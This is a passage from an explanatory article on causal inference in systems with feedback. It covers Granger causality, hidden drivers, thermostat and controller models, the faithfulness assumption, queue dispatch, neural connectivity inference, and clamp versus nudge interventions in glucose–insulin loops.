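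The information flowing back is also 0.21 bits. Somebody who knows only the first day's discount can guess the second day's correctly 82% of the time, which leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty. Also knowing whether the first day was busy raises this to 90% and reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, a difference of 0.21 bits. The information flowing forward, from the first discount to the first day's trade, is 0.53 bits, and the two add up to the mutual information of 0.74 bits. If the owner tossed a coin on the second morning too, no information would flow back, and observing the discounts would reveal their effect on trade as well as setting them would.

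The result assumes that there is no hidden common cause. Suppose that on a single day the shop is busy and offers a discount if the schools are closed, and is quiet and offers no discount if they are open. Schools are closed on half of all days, nobody recorded the closures, and discounts have no effect on trade. Trade has no influence on the discount either, so the formula predicts no gap between seeing a discount and setting one. The actual gap is one bit, because a discount in the records always means a busy day, while an imposed discount leaves the chance of a busy day at 50%.

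### Why a strong effect can have a low score

Even with every relevant variable on record, the size of a Granger measure can be a poor guide to the size of an effect. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, derived the relationship for a model in which X affects Y but Y does not affect X:

X_{t+1} = qX_t + U

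Y_{t+1} = pY_t + bX_t + V

They compare two measures. The response measure is b²Var(X)/Var(V), the variance that X's usual fluctuations add to the next value of Y, relative to the noise. The Granger measure is the proportional increase in the variance of the forecast errors when the forecaster drops X. The two are related by

Granger measure = response measure × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between X and Y at the same time.

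This is because Y's present value partly predicts X. When the forecaster drops X, the coefficient on Y's present value changes to account for the predictable part of X. The errors grow only by the effect of the remaining part, which has variance Var(X)(1 − ρ²).

For example, let q be 0.9, b be 0.4 and both noises have variance 1, so that the response measure is 0.84. If p is 0.5, ρ² is 0.53 and the Granger measure is 0.40. If p is −0.9, so that Y tends to swing from one side of its average to the other, ρ² is 0.04 and the Granger measure is 0.81. X has the same effect on the next value of Y in both cases, but the Granger measure doubles because Y responds differently to its own past. Ranking causes by their Granger measures can therefore put them in the wrong order. In this model, however, a Granger measure of zero means that b is zero unless X and Y are perfectly correlated.

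The Granger measure falls further below the response measure when the test also allows for other variables that predict X, or for a longer past. Cattafesta and colleagues compared the two measures in brain scans of ten people at rest, each with 1,200 samples of activity in 80 regions grouped into eight networks. The average Granger measure between networks was 39.4% below the response measure when they allowed only for the receiving network's own activity, and 73.0% below when they also allowed for all the other regions. The overall pattern of strong and weak links remained similar.

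Both measures behind these percentages come from one regression fitted to passive recordings. The response measure is calculated from the regression's coefficients, not observed by stimulating anyone's brain. Within such a model, it can never be smaller than the Granger measure. If something unrecorded affected several regions at once, the coefficients would be wrong, and so would both measures. Cattafesta and colleagues acknowledge that with variables missing, the Granger measure could be higher or lower than the true response. Their result shows how strongly shared activity can lower a Granger score, but not how a network would respond to stimulation.

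### Hidden drivers

A barometer passes a Granger test for storms because its needle falls hours before a storm arrives, which improves a forecast based on past storms alone. The needle would add nothing if the investigator also recorded the air pressure. In general, an unmeasured variable that affects X before it affects Y makes X look like a cause of Y.

In their molecular study, Del Tatto and colleagues simulated a particle moving at random over an energy landscape with several valleys, and recorded two of its coordinates, X and Y. In one version of the landscape, transfer entropy at long delays ran almost entirely from X to Y. They then intervened by moving the particle to a different value of X or Y and letting it go. Changing X had a lasting effect on Y, while changing Y had only a brief effect on X, consistent with the transfer entropy.

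A second energy landscape had the same shape in X and Y as the first, and the transfer entropy again pointed from X to Y. But this landscape had another valley, behind a higher barrier than any of the others, that only a third coordinate, Z, could distinguish. The effect of moving X died out much sooner than the transfer entropy implied, whereas moving Z had a long-lasting effect on both X and Y. The slow association between X and Y came from Z. Only the intervention distinguished the two landscapes. Del Tatto and colleagues conclude that a one-way transfer of information is not sufficient evidence of a causal link.

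Their other simulations show that one-way transfer can also occur when influence runs both ways. In one, the landscape was symmetric in X and Y, so each pulled on the other in the same way, but Y met a tenth of the friction and settled much faster. At longer delays, information passed only from X to Y, because by then Y had lost any trace of its own earlier position, while X had barely moved. The asymmetry came from this difference in speed and was not proof that there was no loop.

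Adding data, even from more places, does not remove the influence of an unmeasured common cause. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a retailer with shops in several regions, where unrecorded consumer sentiment affects the sales of two product categories. Sales of one category then help to predict sales of the other in every region. An association that holds across many places is often treated as a sign of causation, but here the effect of sentiment is just as stable.

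A promotion that changes how strongly one category's sales affect another's does help, because the causal link changes in the regions with the promotion while the association due to sentiment stays the same. Zhang and colleagues fit a model with a set of links common to all regions, a few regional departures from it, and a hidden component. For a linear version, they prove that the method can work out which regions had an intervention on a link without being told, provided the intervention is large enough and affects at least one region but fewer than half, so that most regions still show the ordinary strength of the link. They also assume that the hidden influence is the same in every region. If sentiment changed in the regions that ran the promotion, its effect could be mistaken for a causal link.

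### Missing intermediates and inaccurate measurements

Leaving out an intermediate variable causes a milder error. Cattafesta and colleagues model a flowing fluid as a simple chain of eight cells. At each step, a cell keeps 80% of its value and receives 20% of its upstream neighbour's. The first cell directly affects only the second. When all eight cells are recorded, the first adds nothing to a one-step-ahead forecast of the fourth.

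An investigator with sensors only in the first and fourth cells would find that the first helps to predict the fourth, and might draw a direct arrow between them. The first cell does affect the fourth, but through the cells between them. Pushing the first by one unit moves the fourth by 0.25 units fourteen or fifteen steps later. The mistake would matter only to someone who planned to change something in between, for example by blocking the second cell.

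Inaccurate measurement can create an influence in the wrong direction. Butler and colleagues give a pair of equations without any noise, in which X affects Y but Y does not affect X:

X_{t+1} = 3.9X_t − 3.9X_t²

Y_{t+1} = 3.7Y_t − 3.7Y_t² − 0.74X_tY_t

Two successive values of Y are enough to solve the second equation for X_t, and the first equation then gives X_{t+1}. Y contains information about its cause, so it predicts X. Butler and colleagues conclude that a test would wrongly find that Y Granger-causes X. This requires some imperfection, such as a noisy measurement of X or a regression that assumes the wrong form. Otherwise, the current value of X determines its next value exactly and leaves no error for Y to reduce. Convergent cross-mapping uses the same information. It tests whether X can be recovered from the history of Y and treats success as evidence that X affects Y, though it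 can find influence in both directions when X drives Y very strongly.

### Sampling slower than the loop

Suppose that price and sales each respond to the other one day later, and that there are no other influences except independent noise:

X_{t+1} = 0.8Y_t + U

Y_{t+1} = −0.5X_t + V

With daily records, the two regressions recover both effects. Now suppose that somebody records the market only every second day. Substituting one equation into the other gives

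X_{t+2} = −0.4X_t + noise, Y_{t+2} = −0.4Y_t + noise.

If price affects the next day's sales and sales affect the next day's price, there are two separate chains. One runs from Monday's price to Tuesday's sales to Wednesday's price, and the other from Monday's sales to Tuesday's price to Wednesday's sales. A record kept every second day contains the prices from one chain and the sales from the other, so the recorded series are independent. Neither helps to predict the other, and no test could find the feedback loop in them.

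With records every third day, X and Y again predict each other, but with the signs reversed. Each unit of X goes with a rise of 0.2 in the next recorded Y, although X lowers Y directly, and each unit of Y goes with a fall of 0.32 in the next recorded X. These figures correctly describe the effect of a brief change in either variable three days later, after it has passed around the loop. They do not give the effect of holding the price (X) one unit higher, which would lower average daily sales (Y) by 0.5.

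With weekly totals, most of the influence falls within a single week and appears as a same-week correlation, with no time order to show its direction. Butler and colleagues cite a proof that causal structure cannot be determined from data sampled too slowly. This is a particular problem for brain scans. The scanner in the study by Cattafesta and colleagues took one sample every 0.72 seconds, while neurons affect each other within milliseconds. Slightly slower sampling can still be useful because it smooths out irrelevant fluctuations, and in continuously changing systems an effect may be easier to detect at a longer delay. An investigator therefore has to know roughly how fast the feedback acts before choosing a sampling interval.

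### Information transfer and mechanism

Some researchers reply that the measures were never meant to meet the standard applied in these examples. Adam Barrett and Lionel Barnett argued in 2013 that Granger causality is not intended to reconstruct the mechanism that produced the data. Joseph Lizier and Mikhail Prokopenko had distinguished information transfer from causal effect in 2010. They recommended first measuring causal effects to establish a system's structure, then using transfer entropy to describe how the system processes information on that structure.

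On this view, a Granger score reflects how much new information X provides about Y, so a low score can be correct even when X strongly affects Y. Y's past may already contain most of the information X could provide. The barometer's score is also correct, because its readings provide new information about storms to anyone who has no other source.

The defence works for questions about prediction. Transfer entropy measures how much the recent activity of one brain region helps predict the next activity of another, which a neuroscientist may want to know. It does not help a surgeon decide which region to stimulate. Chibbaro and colleagues make the same distinction between "observational" and "interventional" causality, and note that the observational measures depend entirely on the choice of variables, since a cause missing from the regression cannot appear in the result. Researchers go wrong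 when they use an information measure to decide on an intervention, a mistake that the word "causality" in the name encourages.

### When prediction is enough

Predictive dependence implies an effect under some conditions, which Michael Eichler and Vanessa Didelez, and separately Halbert White and Xun Lu, studied in 2010. Suppose that the next value of Y depends only on some of the recorded past and on fresh noise that is independent of that past. If X does not appear in Y's structural equation, the rest of the recorded past already contains everything that determines Y except the noise, so adding X cannot improve the forecast. Therefore, if adding X does improve the forecast, X must be in the equation.

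Each step of this argument needs an assumption:

- No unrecorded variable affects both X and Y. White and Lu's version is that, given the recorded past, X is independent of the unrecorded causes of Y.
- Effects take at least one sampling interval, so that nothing passes between X and Y within a single record.
- The forecast includes enough of the past, for every recorded series, to cover the slowest effect.
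- The measurements are accurate enough for the recorded past to stand in for the real one.
- The equation for Y stays the same when somebody sets X. Eichler and Didelez state this condition explicitly, and it is the property that Haavelmo called autonomy.

Records alone cannot confirm the first and last of these assumptions. In the shop where discounts coincided with school holidays, the books would not have shown that a cause was missing.

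When the assumptions hold and the system is linear, passive records can show how large each causal effect is and when it occurs, as well as whether it exists. Chibbaro and colleagues give the formula for when the investigator records every variable and each step depends only on the one before. If C₀ is the table of covariances between the variables at the same time, and C_t is the table of covariances between their values now and t steps later, then C_t multiplied by the inverse of C₀ gives the average response of every variable, t steps later, to a small push on any other. For the daily market above, the formula gives a change in sales of −0.5 one day after a one-unit push on the price, zero after two days and +0.2 after three.

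X can affect Y without helping to predict it. Its effects along two paths to Y may cancel, or a controller may offset the effect as it happens. X may also be so predictable from the other recorded variables that it adds no information beyond them, which is the limit of the correlation penalty as ρ² approaches 1.

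## Loops that hide an effect or suggest a false one

A thermostat turns the furnace up on cold days and down on mild ones, which keeps the room near 20 degrees all winter. A householder who compared daily fuel use with the indoor temperature would find almost no relationship, and might conclude that the furnace does not heat the house. Fuel use would closely follow the outdoor temperature, although the heating system neither measures nor affects it.

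A passage from the economics blog Worthwhile Canadian Initiative, quoted in The American Prospect, uses a car to illustrate how feedback can hide an effect. A passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a driver keep a constant speed on a hilly road. The pedal moves and the slope changes while the speed stays the same, so neither seems to affect the speed.

### Friedman's thermostat

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is responsible for keeping prices stable. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Milton Friedman (2003) compared inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good one.

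Friedman's explanation starts from the identity that the quantity of money times its velocity, the rate at which it changes hands, equals the price level times output. Velocity had risen to nearly 20% above its trend by 1997 and was back on trend by the second quarter of 2003. The Fed let the money supply grow by only 3.2% a year while velocity was rising and by 7.5% a year while it was falling. Inflation stayed low and fairly steady throughout.

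Money growth more than doubled while inflation barely moved, so an economist with only these records could infer that money has no effect on prices. Friedman, by contrast, held that inflation is always a monetary phenomenon.

Money growth and velocity would move in opposite directions even if money had no effect on prices. Economists calculate velocity by dividing the value of output by the quantity of money, so if prices and output grow steadily, faster money growth lowers velocity by arithmetic. The earlier decades are better evidence because money growth per unit of output and inflation both fluctuated widely. But Friedman also noted that central banks in New Zealand, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Australia all improved at about the same time, and credited this to a change in economic theory. Milder disturbances could also have made inflation steadier everywhere, just as even a room without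 a thermostat keeps a steady temperature in mild weather.

### A heater with a known effect

A small model shows what the records of a controlled system contain. Let y be the temperature of a room and u the heater's output, each measured from its usual level:

y = 2u + v

u = −4y + r

The disturbance v represents the weather and everything else that warms or cools the room, and has variance 1. The term r changes when somebody adjusts the thermostat's set point. It is independent of v and has variance R. Each extra unit of heat raises the temperature by 2, which is the one-way effect of u on y. The thermostat cuts the heat by 4 units for each unit of warming.

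Solving the two equations together gives

y = (2r + v)/9, u = (r − 4v)/9.

A disturbance that would have warmed the room by one unit now warms it by a ninth of a unit. (The product of the two effects is −8, so this loop settles only if the thermostat adjusts gradually.)

The covariance of u and y is (2R − 4)/81 and the variance of u is (R + 16)/81, so a regression of temperature on heat has the slope

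(2R − 4)/(R + 16).

This is Haavelmo's formula for the market, with different numbers.

| Variance of r (R) | Slope of y on u | Correlation of u and y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.12 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.875 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 1.69 | 0.91 |

If nobody touches the dial, R is zero and u always equals −4y. Regressing y on u then gives a perfect fit with a slope of −0.25, which is the thermostat's equation solved for y. Anyone who read that slope as the heater's effect would conclude that heating cools the room.

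At R = 2, the covariance between heat and temperature that comes from the dial cancels the covariance that comes from the weather. If the dial and the weather are both Gaussian, heat and temperature are then independent, and no statistical test on those two variables alone could find a connection. The slope approaches the true value of 2 only as R grows. Even when the dial's standard deviation is ten times the weather's, the slope is about 15% too low. Someone who had also recorded r could use it to recover the true value, because r changes the heat for reasons unrelated to the weather.

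Even good weather records can leave a large error in the estimated effect. An investigator who measured all of v could regress y on u and v together and recover the true effect of 2, provided R is above zero. If R is zero, u is always −4v/9, so regression cannot separate their effects. If the weather data account for only 90% of the variance of v, the formula still holds with the remaining 10% in place of the whole, and the slope is (2R − 0.4)/(R + 1.6). At R = 2 this is 1, half the true effect, and at R = 0 it is still −0.25.

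### Strong links with no correlation

The thermostat in this model only reduces disturbances. Many real controllers go further and keep changing their output until the error has gone. Richard Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated one. Its output O changes at a rate of k times the error, which is the set point minus the temperature P. The temperature is the sum of the output and a disturbance D. Kennaway kept the set point at zero, let the disturbance drift randomly over about a second, and gave the controller a gain k of 100, so that it responded in about a hundredth of a second. A run of 1,000 simulated seconds gave these correlations:

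| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and temperature | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and temperature | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | No | −0.999 |

The first correlation is near zero because, with the set point at zero, the temperature is proportional to the rate of change of the output O. The average of O multiplied by its rate of change, over a time T, is [O(T)² − O(0)²]/(2T). If O stays bounded, this average approaches zero as T grows, whatever the value of k.

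The correlation of 0.043 between the temperature and the disturbance can also be derived. Because the temperature is uncorrelated with the output, its covariance with the disturbance equals its own variance, so the correlation is the standard deviation of the temperature divided by that of the disturbance. Kennaway's controller kept the temperature's standard deviation 23.2 times smaller than the disturbance's, and 1/23.2 is 0.043. Kennaway treats this as indistinguishable from zero, since two unrelated series of this kind often have a correlation of 0.02 or more by chance. But it is a small real correlation that shrinks as control improves.

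In another simulation, the set point varied as much as the disturbance. The output had a correlation of about 0.7 or −0.7 with each of the set point, the disturbance and the temperature. Its correlation with the error, its only direct cause, was −0.002.

Kennaway also split the disturbance into a measured part and an unmeasured part with a tenth of the variance. The temperature is exactly the sum of the output and the whole disturbance. When the unmeasured part was left out, the sum had a correlation of only 0.13 with the temperature, because the unmeasured part varied about seven times as much as the well-controlled temperature.

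In another simulation, the disturbances changed ten times faster than the controller responded. The controller's output no longer mirrored the disturbance, but it was still uncorrelated with the temperature.

### Faithfulness

Algorithms that learn causal graphs from data generally assume the Markov condition and faithfulness. The Markov condition is that variables without a causal connection are independent. Faithfulness is roughly the converse, that causally connected variables are dependent unless the graph itself implies they are independent. An algorithm that drops the link between any two uncorrelated variables would connect Kennaway's furnace to the weather and leave the room temperature unconnected.

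The usual defence of faithfulness is that an exact cancellation has probability zero, in the same sense as the exceptions to the causal hierarchy theorem. This holds for the heater model, whose correlation vanishes only when R is exactly 2, but not for Kennaway's controller. The correlation between the controller's output and the temperature is zero for every gain at which the loop is stable, and a longer record only brings the estimate closer to zero. Engineers and evolution both favour systems that hold important quantities steady, so such cases are not coincidences.

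Naftali Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, accepts most of this. Weinberger distinguishes controlled systems from cases where two paths cancel, as when exercise burns calories but also makes a person eat more. In a controlled system, a single loop gradually removes the effect of each disturbance, so the probability-zero defence does not apply, and Weinberger expects failures of faithfulness to be widespread.

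Weinberger nevertheless denies that they harm causal inference, and uses the Watt governor to explain why. The governor is a device on a steam engine with two balls on hinged arms. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close a valve, so less steam enters and the engine slows. Suppose an extra load briefly slows the engine. A moment later, the speed depends on that load. A hundred time steps later, a causal chain still leads from that load to the speed, but the two are uncorrelated.

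On Weinberger's account, faithfulness fails only because this description applies a short-term model to a long period. A short-term model correctly includes the effect of the load, while a long-run model correctly omits the effect of a brief disturbance. In the same sense, turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat does not cause the room's long-run temperature.

This defends the models but is less help to someone trying to find the right one. An investigator with monthly records of fuel and temperature may not know that a thermostat exists or how fast it works. The direction of an arrow can also depend on the time scale. In the short run the engine's speed sets the angle of the governor's arms, whereas in Weinberger's long-run model the angle determines the speed by regulating the steam.

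Weinberger (2025) points out in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that the governor matches the supply of steam to the demand, rather than holding the speed constant as it is commonly described. A lasting increase in load leaves the engine running slightly slower. Similarly, in the heater model, a lasting disturbance of one unit leaves the room a ninth of a unit warmer. Long and accurate records would show these lasting changes, so a governor hides less of a disturbance's effect than Kennaway's controller does.

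### Perfect adaptation

Tineke Blom and Joris Mooij study perfect adaptation, in which a lasting change in an outside influence moves a variable for a while, but the variable returns to its original value as the system reaches equilibrium. Kennaway's controller adapts perfectly to a lasting change in the disturbance.

Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, use Herbert Simon's method for working out which variables a set of equations determines first. At equilibrium, Kennaway's output has stopped changing, so the error must be zero and the temperature must equal the set point. That equation alone fixes the temperature. The other equation, temperature = output + disturbance, then fixes the output. The resulting graph has arrows from the set point to the temperature, and from the temperature and the disturbance to the output.

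This graph correctly shows which variables are independent. In the simulation with a varying set point, the temperature had a correlation of 0.998 with the set point and −0.03 with the disturbance, and the output had sizeable correlations with both. But the graph is a misleading guide to action. It has no arrow from the heater to the temperature, even though disconnecting the thermostat and turning up the heater would warm the room.

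Blom and Mooij illustrate the danger with a simple search rule called Local Causal Discovery. It applies to three variables C, X and Y, where X does not cause C. If C is associated with X, X is associated with Y, and C is independent of Y given X, the rule is to conclude that X causes Y and that they have no hidden common cause. Applied to Kennaway's set point, temperature and output, the rule would correctly imply that temperature affects output. But temperature and output have a correlation of +0.72, because a higher set point needs more heat, so the investigator would expect warming the room to make the furnace work harder. In fact, the furnace would cut back.

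The two researchers acknowledge that this mismatch between independence and causation is common in a large class of systems with feedback. They draw one graph for the independences and another for the effects of interventions. They also give conditions under which experimental data collected at equilibrium can reveal perfect adaptation. To test the idea, they adapted a model of a chain of proteins that carries signals inside cells, and compared its predictions with simulations and measured protein levels. They suggest that perfect adaptation may explain why algorithms sometimes disagree with biologists about the direction of the links between such proteins.

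Faithfulness therefore remains a reasonable assumption when nothing regulates the variables. If something might be regulating them, the absence of a correlation is poor evidence that there is no effect, and the graph that best fits equilibrium data may give wrong predictions about interventions.

### Queues that hide a slow server

Controllers can also hide faults. Suppose a dispatcher sends each new job to whichever of several computers has the shortest queue, and one computer slows down. Its queue grows, so the dispatcher sends it fewer jobs, and soon its queue is about as long as the others. Xu and Mendelson (2024) call this adaptive information erasure in *Learning Service Slowdown using Observational Data*.

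Xu and Mendelson compare a system in which one server has slowed to a known fraction α of its normal speed with one in which every server is healthy. An operator succeeds by naming the slow server in the first case and raising no alarm in the second. They prove that if the operator scores each server by its own queue lengths and flags one whose score stands out by a fixed proportion, the chance of success in the worse of the two cases falls to zero as the load approaches the system's capacity. This holds for averages and a wide range of other scores, for any size of slowdown and any fixed number of observations.

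Their remedy is to work out, for each snapshot of the queues, which server the dispatcher would send the next job to, and to count how often each server is chosen. Near full load, the ratio of the slow server's count to a healthy server's approaches α. With ten servers, one of them at 40% speed, the slow server would receive about 4% of jobs and each of the others about 11%. In an illustration with 30 servers at 95% load, the slow server was obvious from these counts, while the average queue lengths looked much the same before and after the slowdown.

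Xu and Mendelson prove that this method's chance of error falls exponentially with the number of independent snapshots. The method requires that the operator know the dispatcher's rule and that this rule keep the queues stable whenever there is enough total capacity. The theory also assumes that at most one server is slow and that it slowed down before the records begin.

The thermostat is similar. When nobody touches the dial, u equals −4v/9, so the heater's output is an accurate measure of the weather it offsets, while the temperature reflects that weather only faintly. The information that the controller removes from the temperature is in the heater's output. This helps to detect a disturbance, but it does not reveal the heater's effect.

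Xu and Mendelson suggest that the same thing happens among hospitals. Overcrowded emergency departments often divert ambulances to quieter ones, which evens out the crowding. A well-run department may look as busy as a badly run one because it receives the other's patients, so payments tied to congestion could penalise the wrong hospital. The number of diversions would be a better guide to how well each department is run.

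### Connections that do not exist

When the parts of a system reinforce each other strongly, the usual error is to find links that don't exist. Neuroscientists often estimate which neurons connect to which from recordings of their activity, because tracing the connections directly is slow and expensive. If one cell drives two others, the activity of those two will be correlated, and a good method should attribute the correlation to their shared input rather than to a link between them. Das and Fiete (2020) found in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* that even sophisticated methods fail to do this when correlations are strong.

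The study simulated neurons arranged in a ring, so the true wiring was known. Every neuron had the same "Mexican hat" pattern of connections, in which a cell typically excites its near neighbours and inhibits those further away. A single number, r, multiplied all the connections. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), weak connections made the network respond to input like a sensory circuit, medium ones made it amplify the input, and strong ones let it sustain patterns of activity like a memory.

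When connections were strong, a wide range of methods inferred links between neurons that were highly correlated but unconnected. The bias remained even with unlimited data from every cell in the circuit, so it did not come from the kind of hidden drivers that mislead Granger tests. It arises because the statistical model has a different form from the real dynamics, a mismatch that Das and Fiete regard as inevitable for any real brain.

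A much simpler case shows how large such a bias can be. Suppose that cell Z drives cells A and B, which are not connected to each other. Z's activity is Gaussian with variance 1. A and B each receive s(Z + 0.5(Z² − 1)), where s is the strength of the drive, plus their own independent noise with variance 1. An analyst records all three cells indefinitely and predicts B from A and Z with a linear regression. The regression removes only the linear part of the shared drive. The curved part, which has variance 0.5s², remains in both A and B, so the analyst finds a connection from A to B of strength 0.5s²/(0.5s² + 1).

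| Strength of drive (s) | Correlation of A and B | False connection from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

More data would make the estimate of 0.82 more precise without correcting it. Adding Z² to the regression would reduce the estimate to zero, but the analyst would have to know that the relationship with Z was curved. The same mismatch causes little error when the drive is weak and a large error when it is strong. Strong connections in the ring similarly make cells move together, even those with no direct link.

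Das and Fiete therefore propose recording a network while it is far from equilibrium, by applying a simple input that suppresses activity and sampling the cells shortly afterwards. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) adds that this avoids having to stimulate detailed patterns of individual cells and track the results. An earlier version, *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, also suggested injecting strong noise.

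Suppression helps because it breaks up the pattern the whole network was sustaining. Just after suppression, each cell has had time to affect mainly the cells it connects to directly, whereas at equilibrium influence has gone round the network many times. If each trip returns 90% of a change, the eventual response is ten times the initial one, and nine tenths of it comes from later trips. Das and Fiete expect that, with enough data from far out of equilibrium, even simple correlations could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied at equilibrium. They write that the approach "might ameliorate inference bias".

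Later work has tried to reduce the errors with a more flexible model. *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (2025) describes a neural network that learns the wiring while learning to predict spikes, and that allows for unrecorded cells. On simulated rings, it removed false connections better than standard methods. For recordings from mouse cells that track head direction, the inferred wiring agreed with the theory that such cells form a ring. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the simulations because there was no map of the true connections to check it against.

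### Signs of a controller

An unexpectedly steady variable is often the first clue that a controller is present. Kennaway recommends a procedure based on this, the psychologist William Powers's Test for the Controlled Variable. The investigator disturbs something that has a visible physical route to the variable. If the variable barely moves, something must be opposing the disturbance, and the investigator looks for another quantity that changes in the opposite direction. The disturbance has to be small and slow enough for the controller to counteract.

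A steady variable does not by itself show that a controller is at work, since a well-insulated room also keeps its temperature. A furnace burns more fuel when it gets colder outside, while insulation uses no energy. A ball in a bowl also resists a push, but under a constant force it comes to rest at a distance from the centre that depends on the force. A controller that adapts perfectly returns the variable to its starting value even while the disturbance continues.

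A close relationship between two things with no plausible mechanism between them is another clue. In Kennaway's example, a candle next to a thermostat makes the furnace burn less and the rest of the room get colder, so an investigator might search for a sensor that detects candles. The thermostat responds only to its own temperature, whether the heat comes from a candle, a crowd or a warm day.

A slope with an implausible sign, such as one implying that heating cools a room, should also raise suspicion. If fuel use rises whenever the room is slightly cold, the slope may reflect the thermostat's response to temperature rather than the effect of heating on the room.

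More frequent measurements can show the correction in progress. Under perfect adaptation, the variable jumps when conditions change and then drifts back, which monthly averages would miss. Extreme conditions can also reveal an effect that the loop usually hides. If the furnace is already running at full power on the coldest night of the year, the indoor temperature will fall with the temperature outside.

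## Choosing an intervention in a system with feedback

Glucose triggers the release of insulin, and insulin lowers glucose. "The effect of glucose on insulin" could therefore mean the change in insulin when a doctor holds glucose at a higher level, or the change when a doctor adds sugar to the blood and lets the body respond. These quantities differ, so an experimenter has to decide which one to measure.

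### Clamps and nudges

Let X be glucose and Y insulin, each measured as a departure from its average, and suppose that a is −0.5 and b is 0.8. (The values come from one of the five models that fitted the same records, not from real patients.)

A clamp is an intervention that holds a variable at a chosen value. If a doctor holds glucose one unit above its average, the equation X = −0.5Y + U no longer applies, and insulin rises by 0.8 on average. A nudge adds an outside push to a variable and leaves its other causes working. A push of 1 turns the equation for glucose into X = −0.5Y + U + 1. Insulin rises, which lowers glucose, which lowers insulin, and so on in smaller and smaller steps until

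change in X = 1/(1 − ab) = 1/1.4 = 0.714

change in Y = b/(1 − ab) = 0.8/1.4 = 0.571.

A sugar drip can either nudge blood glucose or clamp it. It is a nudge if it delivers extra sugar at a constant rate. In the glucose clamp, a standard technique in diabetes research, the doctor measures blood glucose every few minutes and adjusts the drip to keep glucose at a chosen level.

The clamp measures the one-way effect, 0.8, which is how strongly the pancreas responds to glucose. A doctor who suspects a faulty pancreas needs this number because it does not depend on how well insulin works in the rest of the body. The nudge measures the closed-loop response, 0.571, which the doctor can use to predict what a constant drip will do to this patient. If the patient's tissues became resistant to insulin and a weakened to −0.1, the clamp would still give 0.8, but the nudge would give 0.741.

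A stronger feedback loop widens the gap between an intervention's direct effect and its effect with the loop running. In the heater model, each unit of heat warms the room by 2 units if nothing else changes. Plugging in a space heater that gives one unit of heat warms the room by only 2/9 of a unit, because the thermostat cuts the furnace's heat by 8/9 of a unit. Both figures are correct, but only the second gives the space heater's effect while the thermostat is on.

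After a nudge to X, the experimenter can also find the one-way effect of X on Y by dividing the change in Y by the change in X, which here gives 0.571/0.714 = 0.8. This works only if the nudge affects Y through X alone.

Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025), in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, distinguish two ways of altering a variable without cutting it off from its causes. A shift adds a constant to the variable, as when a school cuts every class by five pupils. A scale intervention multiplies it by a constant, as when doctors raise every patient's dose of a drug by 20%. The operation do(X=x) cannot represent either policy, because each new value depends on what the value would otherwise have been. A shift leaves the strength of a feedback loop unchanged, but a scale intervention changes it, which can determine whether the loop settles.

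### What counts as an intervention

The philosopher James Woodward set out four conditions in *Making Things Happen* (2003). For a manipulation of X to show whether X causes Y:

- It must affect X.
- It must take full control of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- It must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- It must be independent of every other cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X.

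A nudge fails the second condition, but many statisticians still count it as an intervention. Ni, for example, calls a manipulation "perfect" if it removes the usual causes and "soft" if it leaves some of them in place. A nudge must meet the other three conditions.

Swallowing sugar does not isolate the effect of blood glucose on insulin, because it also makes the gut release hormones that stimulate insulin directly. Insulin therefore rises more than it does after an intravenous drip that raises blood glucose by the same amount.

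The fourth condition is easy to break in a feedback loop, because experimenters tend to react to what they see. If a doctor gives more sugar to patients whose insulin looks low, glucose depends on the noise term V in the insulin equation, and the comparison between patients is biased in the same way as a regression on passive records. The glucose clamp also reacts to insulin, since the drip has to run faster when insulin lowers glucose. This does not bias the comparison, because the doctor chose the glucose level in advance and insulin affects only the amount of sugar needed to maintain it.

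The duration of an intervention matters too. *Cyclic Causal Structures* contrasts a sustained intervention, which holds X at a value from some moment onwards, with a point intervention, which disturbs X once and then lets the system run. Its example is a pair of variables that raise each other:

rate of change of X = −0.5X + 0.3Y

rate of change of Y = −0.4Y + 0.2X

If X and Y both start at zero and someone holds X at 2, Y rises towards 1 and stays near it. If someone instead moves X to 2 and then lets go, Y peaks at about 0.35 after two and a half units of time, and then both return to zero.

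In a linear loop, you can predict the result of a lasting push from the effects of a brief one. If glucose and insulin adjust step by step, a push on glucose that lasts for one step changes insulin by 0.8, then by −0.32, then by 0.128, and so on. These changes add up to 0.571, which is the settled response to a constant push of the same size. The rule fails in loops with thresholds, as with a light switch, where a brief press has a permanent effect but half a press has none.

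### Holding an intermediate variable fixed

Glucose also affects insulin indirectly. Glucagon, another hormone from the pancreas, raises glucose and stimulates insulin, while glucose and insulin both suppress it. With Z for glucagon and invented numbers again:

X = −0.5Y + 0.6Z + U

Y = 0.8X + 0.5Z + V

Z = −0.4X − 0.5Y + W

The correct value for glucose's effect on insulin depends on which variables a doctor holds fixed. If the doctor holds glucose at 1, glucagon falls by 0.64. Insulin then rises by 0.48, because the extra glucose directly adds 0.8 and the fall in glucagon subtracts 0.32. To measure only the direct effect, the doctor also has to hold glucagon at its usual level, and insulin then rises by 0.8. If the doctor applies a push of 1 to glucose and holds nothing fixed, insulin rises by only 0.30.

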